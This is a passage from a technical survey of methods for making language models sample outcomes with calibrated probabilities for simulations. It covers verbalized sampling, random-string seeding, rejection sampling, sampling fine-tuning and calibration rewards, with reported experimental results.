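3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the outcome. If the model reports "running" at 98% and "failed" at 2%, a number above 0.98 means that the machine failed.
4. Add the outcome to the text and let the model continue from there.

The number of probabilities the model must report depends on how often the situation changes. One report is enough for a million draws of the machine's first day, but later days need new reports if the machine's history affects its chance of failing. Rounding also matters more in simulation than in ordinary conversation, because if the model rounds a flood risk of 1 in 10,000 down to zero, no rollout will contain a flood.

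On 100 survey questions with five options each, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that GPT-4o's reported distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.22 from the real ones. When GPT-4o instead answered as 100 different people, the distance was 0.46. The reports were still closer on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, with a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people.

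Some simulations need an answer from each person because later events depend on it. For these, the same paper proposes varying the prompt at random between calls. A program picks one of four orders for the options, one of three wordings for the question and one of three positions for the description of the person. This cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 without any extra calls, and the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the real gap more closely. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. The method relies on the model's sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter, so nothing guarantees that the resulting spread is the right size.

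### Verbalized sampling

A request for a story or a line of dialogue has too many possible answers to list, so Zhang and colleagues ask for only a few. In their method, verbalized sampling, they tell the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and give each a numeric probability. In a variant, they ask for responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10.

Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request. If someone asks for one joke, it gives the most familiar one, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a distribution, which can still contain variety.

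In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity of meaning as direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also followed a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model through post-training. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling, roughly two-thirds of the base model's score. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Quality fell when the prompt asked for too many candidates at once, so a long list takes several calls.

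Asking for probabilities may add little variety beyond asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities as well, scored 3.01. The gap was wider for poems, at 2.07 for the plain list and 2.39 with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with that prompt and 87.2% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling.

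More variety also doesn't guarantee the right frequencies. When asked to name American states, Claude Sonnet 4 reported probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. These probabilities are useful for imitating writers, but they don't match the distribution of Americans by state. The variant that asks for unlikely outcomes is even less suitable for a simulator, because it deliberately excludes the most likely ones.

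The most relevant test for simulation used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. The model played the person being persuaded. At each turn it wrote several candidate replies with a probability for each, and a program picked one, either uniformly or according to those probabilities. With this method, GPT-4.1's distribution of donations was about as realistic as that of a small Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations. DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the median human donation than the fine-tuned model did. The simulated people resisted and changed their minds more than they did with direct prompting, though their language was still more complex than that of real participants.

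With five candidates per turn, the model writes four replies that nobody uses. The figures it reports work as relative weights for five kinds of reply. They can't be the probabilities of the exact wordings, since each wording is one of a vast number of possible strings. If the model leaves a kind of reply off the list, the simulation can't produce it in that turn.

### Randomness from the model's own text

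A model can also make its own random numbers. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) introduced a prompt that tells the model to write a random string and then manipulate it to choose an answer. The model works out the method itself, and often it adds up the characters' numeric codes and takes the remainder after division.

Suppose a coin should land heads 30% of the time and the model writes "k7#Q". The characters' ASCII codes are 107, 55, 35 and 81, which add up to 278. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 8. Remainders of 0, 1 and 2 mean heads and the rest mean tails, so the result is tails.

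The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. If each character independently has an odd code with probability *p*, and the model tosses a fair coin by checking whether the sum of *n* codes is odd or even, the total variation distance from a fair coin is

$$\tfrac12\,|1-2p|^n$$

When *p* is 80%, the distance is 0.30 with one character but 0.003 with ten. Misaki and Akiba prove similar results for more than two options. They also prove similar results for characters that depend on each other, using a more elaborate calculation, provided each character keeps some randomness of its own.

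They tested each model on the 30% coin in ten runs of 100 tosses. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 1,000. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

| Model | Direct request | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 |
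| Ordinary random number generator | 1.9 | – |

A model that answers "tails" every time scores 117.3. With the string, GPT-4o's score corresponds to missing the target by roughly 13 percentage points in a run of 100 tosses, while DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as a real generator. A model using the string also avoided losing at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that exploit patterns in an opponent's moves. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong, and some models use only the first character, which brings the bias back.

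Newer models' strings were far from random. For *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected a thousand strings from each of six models. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", and characters that never change add no randomness, however long the string is.

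Their method, published in August 2026, has the model write two strings, shuffle each, and compare them one position at a time. The model records 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. For the strings "K7mP" and "x2Rq", this gives 0, 1, 1, 0. As a binary number, 0110 is 6, and dividing by 16 gives 0.375. For the 30% coin, numbers below 0.3 mean heads, so 0.375 means tails. The full method uses 16-character strings, which allow 65,536 values.

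The comparison helps because a model that overuses "#" will do so in both strings, so neither gets an advantage. Ties count as 0, so if the two characters match 10% of the time, a 1 comes up 45% of the time instead of 50%. This only works if the two strings are independent, which is doubtful when one model writes both in the same answer.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions, with 200 draws per run. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the share of draws below any value and the correct share. A perfect sampler would exceed 0.096 only about 5% of the time. These are the results for a number between 0 and 1:

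| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |

Using two strings gave the lowest statistic in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution, but Claude Opus 4.6's statistic stayed above 0.096 on all five distributions. In most cases the error was already present once the model had compared the strings, before any further arithmetic. Strings from an ordinary program reduced the error further, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' earlier finding that models use a supplied random number well.

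Guo and colleagues object to relying on outside generators because a model that has to call one has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". This may matter to someone studying what models can do unaided, but not to someone who only wants a simulation with the right frequencies. Invented strings are useful mainly where the model has no tools, and a single toss takes hundreds of tokens or more.

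### Accepting and rejecting proposals

Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. A program proposes an outcome *x* from a distribution *Q* that it can sample, and accepts it with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where *P* is the target distribution and *M* is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. To get 30% heads from a fair coin, *M* is $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$. The program then always accepts tails and accepts heads with probability $0.3/(1.4\times0.5)$, or 3/7.

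| Proposal | Number in 1,000 tosses | Probability of acceptance | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 500 | 3/7 | 214 |
| Tails | 500 | 1 | 500 |

Heads make up 214 of the 714 accepted tosses, or 30%. *Flipping Against All Odds* proposed a version in June 2025 in which a program tosses the fair coin and the language model accepts or rejects each result based on a description of both distributions.

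The model still has to accept heads at random, with probability 3/7. The method helps partly because errors in this choice do less harm. If the model accepts heads with probability *a*, the final share of heads is $a/(1+a)$, so an error of 10 percentage points in *a* changes the final share by only about 5. A model that always accepts heads produces 50% heads, which is 20 points too many, whereas a model that answers "heads" to every direct request is off by 70. The method doesn't help a model that never accepts heads.

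The researchers tested four models on 101 target probabilities from 0% to 100%, with 100 samples for each. Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from 19.6 percentage points to 6.0. Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 3 points with 100 samples, so some bias remained. Average error also fell by more than half for most of the other combinations of model and wording.

Part of the gain came from the wording rather than the algorithm. When the program always proposed the same outcome, so that all the randomness had to come from the model, the error was still only 11.7 points. The model often left *M* out of its calculation, but instructing it to include *M* raised the full method's error from 6.0 points to 7.3. This increase would have been hard to predict from the mathematics, which is a reason to retest the method on each new model.

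With fair proposals, the method needs at most two calls on average per accepted sample. A greater problem is that a program with a fair coin can produce 30% heads without a language model. Rejection by a language model would be worth using if the model could judge outcomes whose odds no program can calculate, such as paragraphs of a story. The experiments cover only single coin tosses and the number of heads in several tosses.

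### Training a model to sample

Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned the model instead of changing the prompt. They trained it in two ways on requests for one random number from a named distribution.

The first way uses soft targets, which give the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose each digit is one token, and the answer should be 12 with a probability of 50%, 15 with 20% and 30 with 30%. The researchers arrange the answers in a tree, in which answers with the same first digits share a branch. The target for each token is the total probability of the answers that are still possible after it, divided by the total probability of those that were possible before it. The target for 1 as the first digit is therefore 70%, and the target for 2 after that 1 is 50/70, or about 71%.

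| Digits so far | Targets for the next digit |
|---|---|
| None | "1" 70%, "3" 30% |
| 1 | "2" 71.4%, "5" 28.6% |
| 3 | "0" 100% |

The model then writes "12" with a probability of $0.7 \times 0.714$, or 50%, the correct value. After each complete number, the target is a marker that ends the answer. Training minimises the KL divergence between these targets and the model's probabilities.

The second way is to train the model with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on hard targets, which are answers that a program draws from the correct distribution. About half the examples then have the answer "12". This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples, so both methods have the same optimum. Hard targets are simpler to produce, but each one is only a single draw, and training on them took about ten times as many steps in these experiments.

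The study covered 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and 36 families of distributions. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 24 families and held out the other 12 for testing. Some of the held-out families closely resembled the training families, but one had four separate peaks, a shape absent from training. Fine-tuning reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, both on the held-out families and on new settings of the familiar ones. Soft and hard targets worked about equally well. Prompting the original models to use a random string was less reliable and used more compute per draw.

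The effect extended to open-ended requests such as naming an animal or a city. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers in 100 responses to each request rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B, and it rose significantly for 8 of the 12 models. These requests have no agreed distribution, so the test measures variety rather than calibration. The transfer was weaker where the right distribution was known. When Qwen3-14B wrote exam questions, the total variation distance of its correct answers from an even spread over A, B, C and D fell from 0.28 to 0.18. Greater variety can also come with lower quality. On a benchmark of open-ended writing, GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers, but its score for useful ones fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

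The clearest loss was in arithmetic reasoning. Average scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell substantially, perhaps because the training examples were short answers without reasoning. The overall score on five tests of general ability fell for most models. With soft targets, it fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for GPT-OSS-20B but rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B. Most models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, so the training hadn't simply flattened all their probabilities.

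*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also trains models to cover whole distributions, using a wider range of tasks. On tasks from sources outside its training data, its models were better calibrated than both the base and the instruction-tuned versions in 9 of 15 comparisons.

### Why rewards for calibrated answers don't fix the coin

Developers can also add calibration to the reward in reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues do this for questions with an answer key. The model writes eight answers to each question, and another program checks which ones mean the same thing. An answer that matches a share *s* of the others gets a calibration reward of *s* if it is correct and $1-s$ if it is wrong, on top of the usual reward for being correct.

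Suppose three of the eight answers are wrong. If all three are the same, each matches two of the other seven answers and gets a reward of 5/7. If all three differ, each gets a reward of 1. The model therefore learns to vary its wrong answers and repeat its correct ones, which makes agreement a useful sign of correctness. Over four sets of questions, the average calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for a Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.111 for a Qwen model and from 0.201 to 0.130 for a Mistral model. On the questions used for training, all three were slightly less accurate than after ordinary training for correctness. Llama's accuracy, for example, was 27% instead of 31%.

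Suppose the question is how a coin will land, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the answer key records a real toss. If a share *q* of a large group of answers is "heads", the average calibration reward is *q* when the key is heads and $1-q$ when it is tails. Over many tosses, this reward is highest when every answer is "heads", as is the usual reward for correct guesses, so a simulated coin would never land tails.

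A reward for sampling has to be based on the frequencies in a group of answers. Ten answers about this coin should score highest when six are "heads", regardless of the next real toss. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests such rewards but doesn't test them, and Arabi and colleagues have used one that compares a model's samples with a stated distribution. In both cases, someone still has to state the distribution.

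### Can one model do both jobs?

People want an assistant to give its best answer every time, but they want a simulator's answers to vary as real outcomes do. In principle, one model can do both, because its probabilities depend on the prompt. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model can always say "heads" when asked for its best guess and say "heads" with 60% probability when asked to toss the coin. Training doesn't mathematically require the model to use the same distribution for both prompts. Qwen3-14B became a better sampler and also scored higher on general tests, which suggests that better sampling doesn't have to make a model a worse assistant.

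Current post-training, however, tends to make a model strongly favor one answer on both prompts. Where the base model is available, a developer can use it for simulation instead, but it follows instructions less well and its long texts are less coherent.

Several methods combine a base model with its instruction-tuned version. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averages the weights of the two models and reports a SimBench score of 20.4 for the best mixture, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one. This suggests that each model had something the other lacked, but 20.4 is still only half the best score on that benchmark. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some of the base model's layers back into the tuned model, which increased the variety of correct answers while keeping most answers correct. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned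 Model Collaboration* (2025) switches between the two models from one token to the next, so both have to be running.

A separate simulator is the safer choice for a developer who has the resources for one. It can be a small addition to an existing model. Baldelli and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, which a program can switch on for simulation and off for everything else. The assistant would then keep its arithmetic ability, and the simulator could use a calculator for arithmetic.

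Switching by instruction would be more convenient, and *PRISM* (2026) takes a step towards this by training a model to turn different noise signals into different valid answers to the same prompt. Users can change the noise to get varied answers, but the model does not necessarily give those answers with the correct probabilities.

A single instruction is also too coarse for many simulations. When a simulated shopkeeper adds up a bill, the total should usually be right, but whether the next customer pays in cash should be left to chance. Both may occur in the same sentence, so the model has to recognise which tokens it should work out and which it should sample at random. Baldelli and colleagues tested sampling and arithmetic on separate prompts, so their results don't show whether a model can switch between the two within one rollout.
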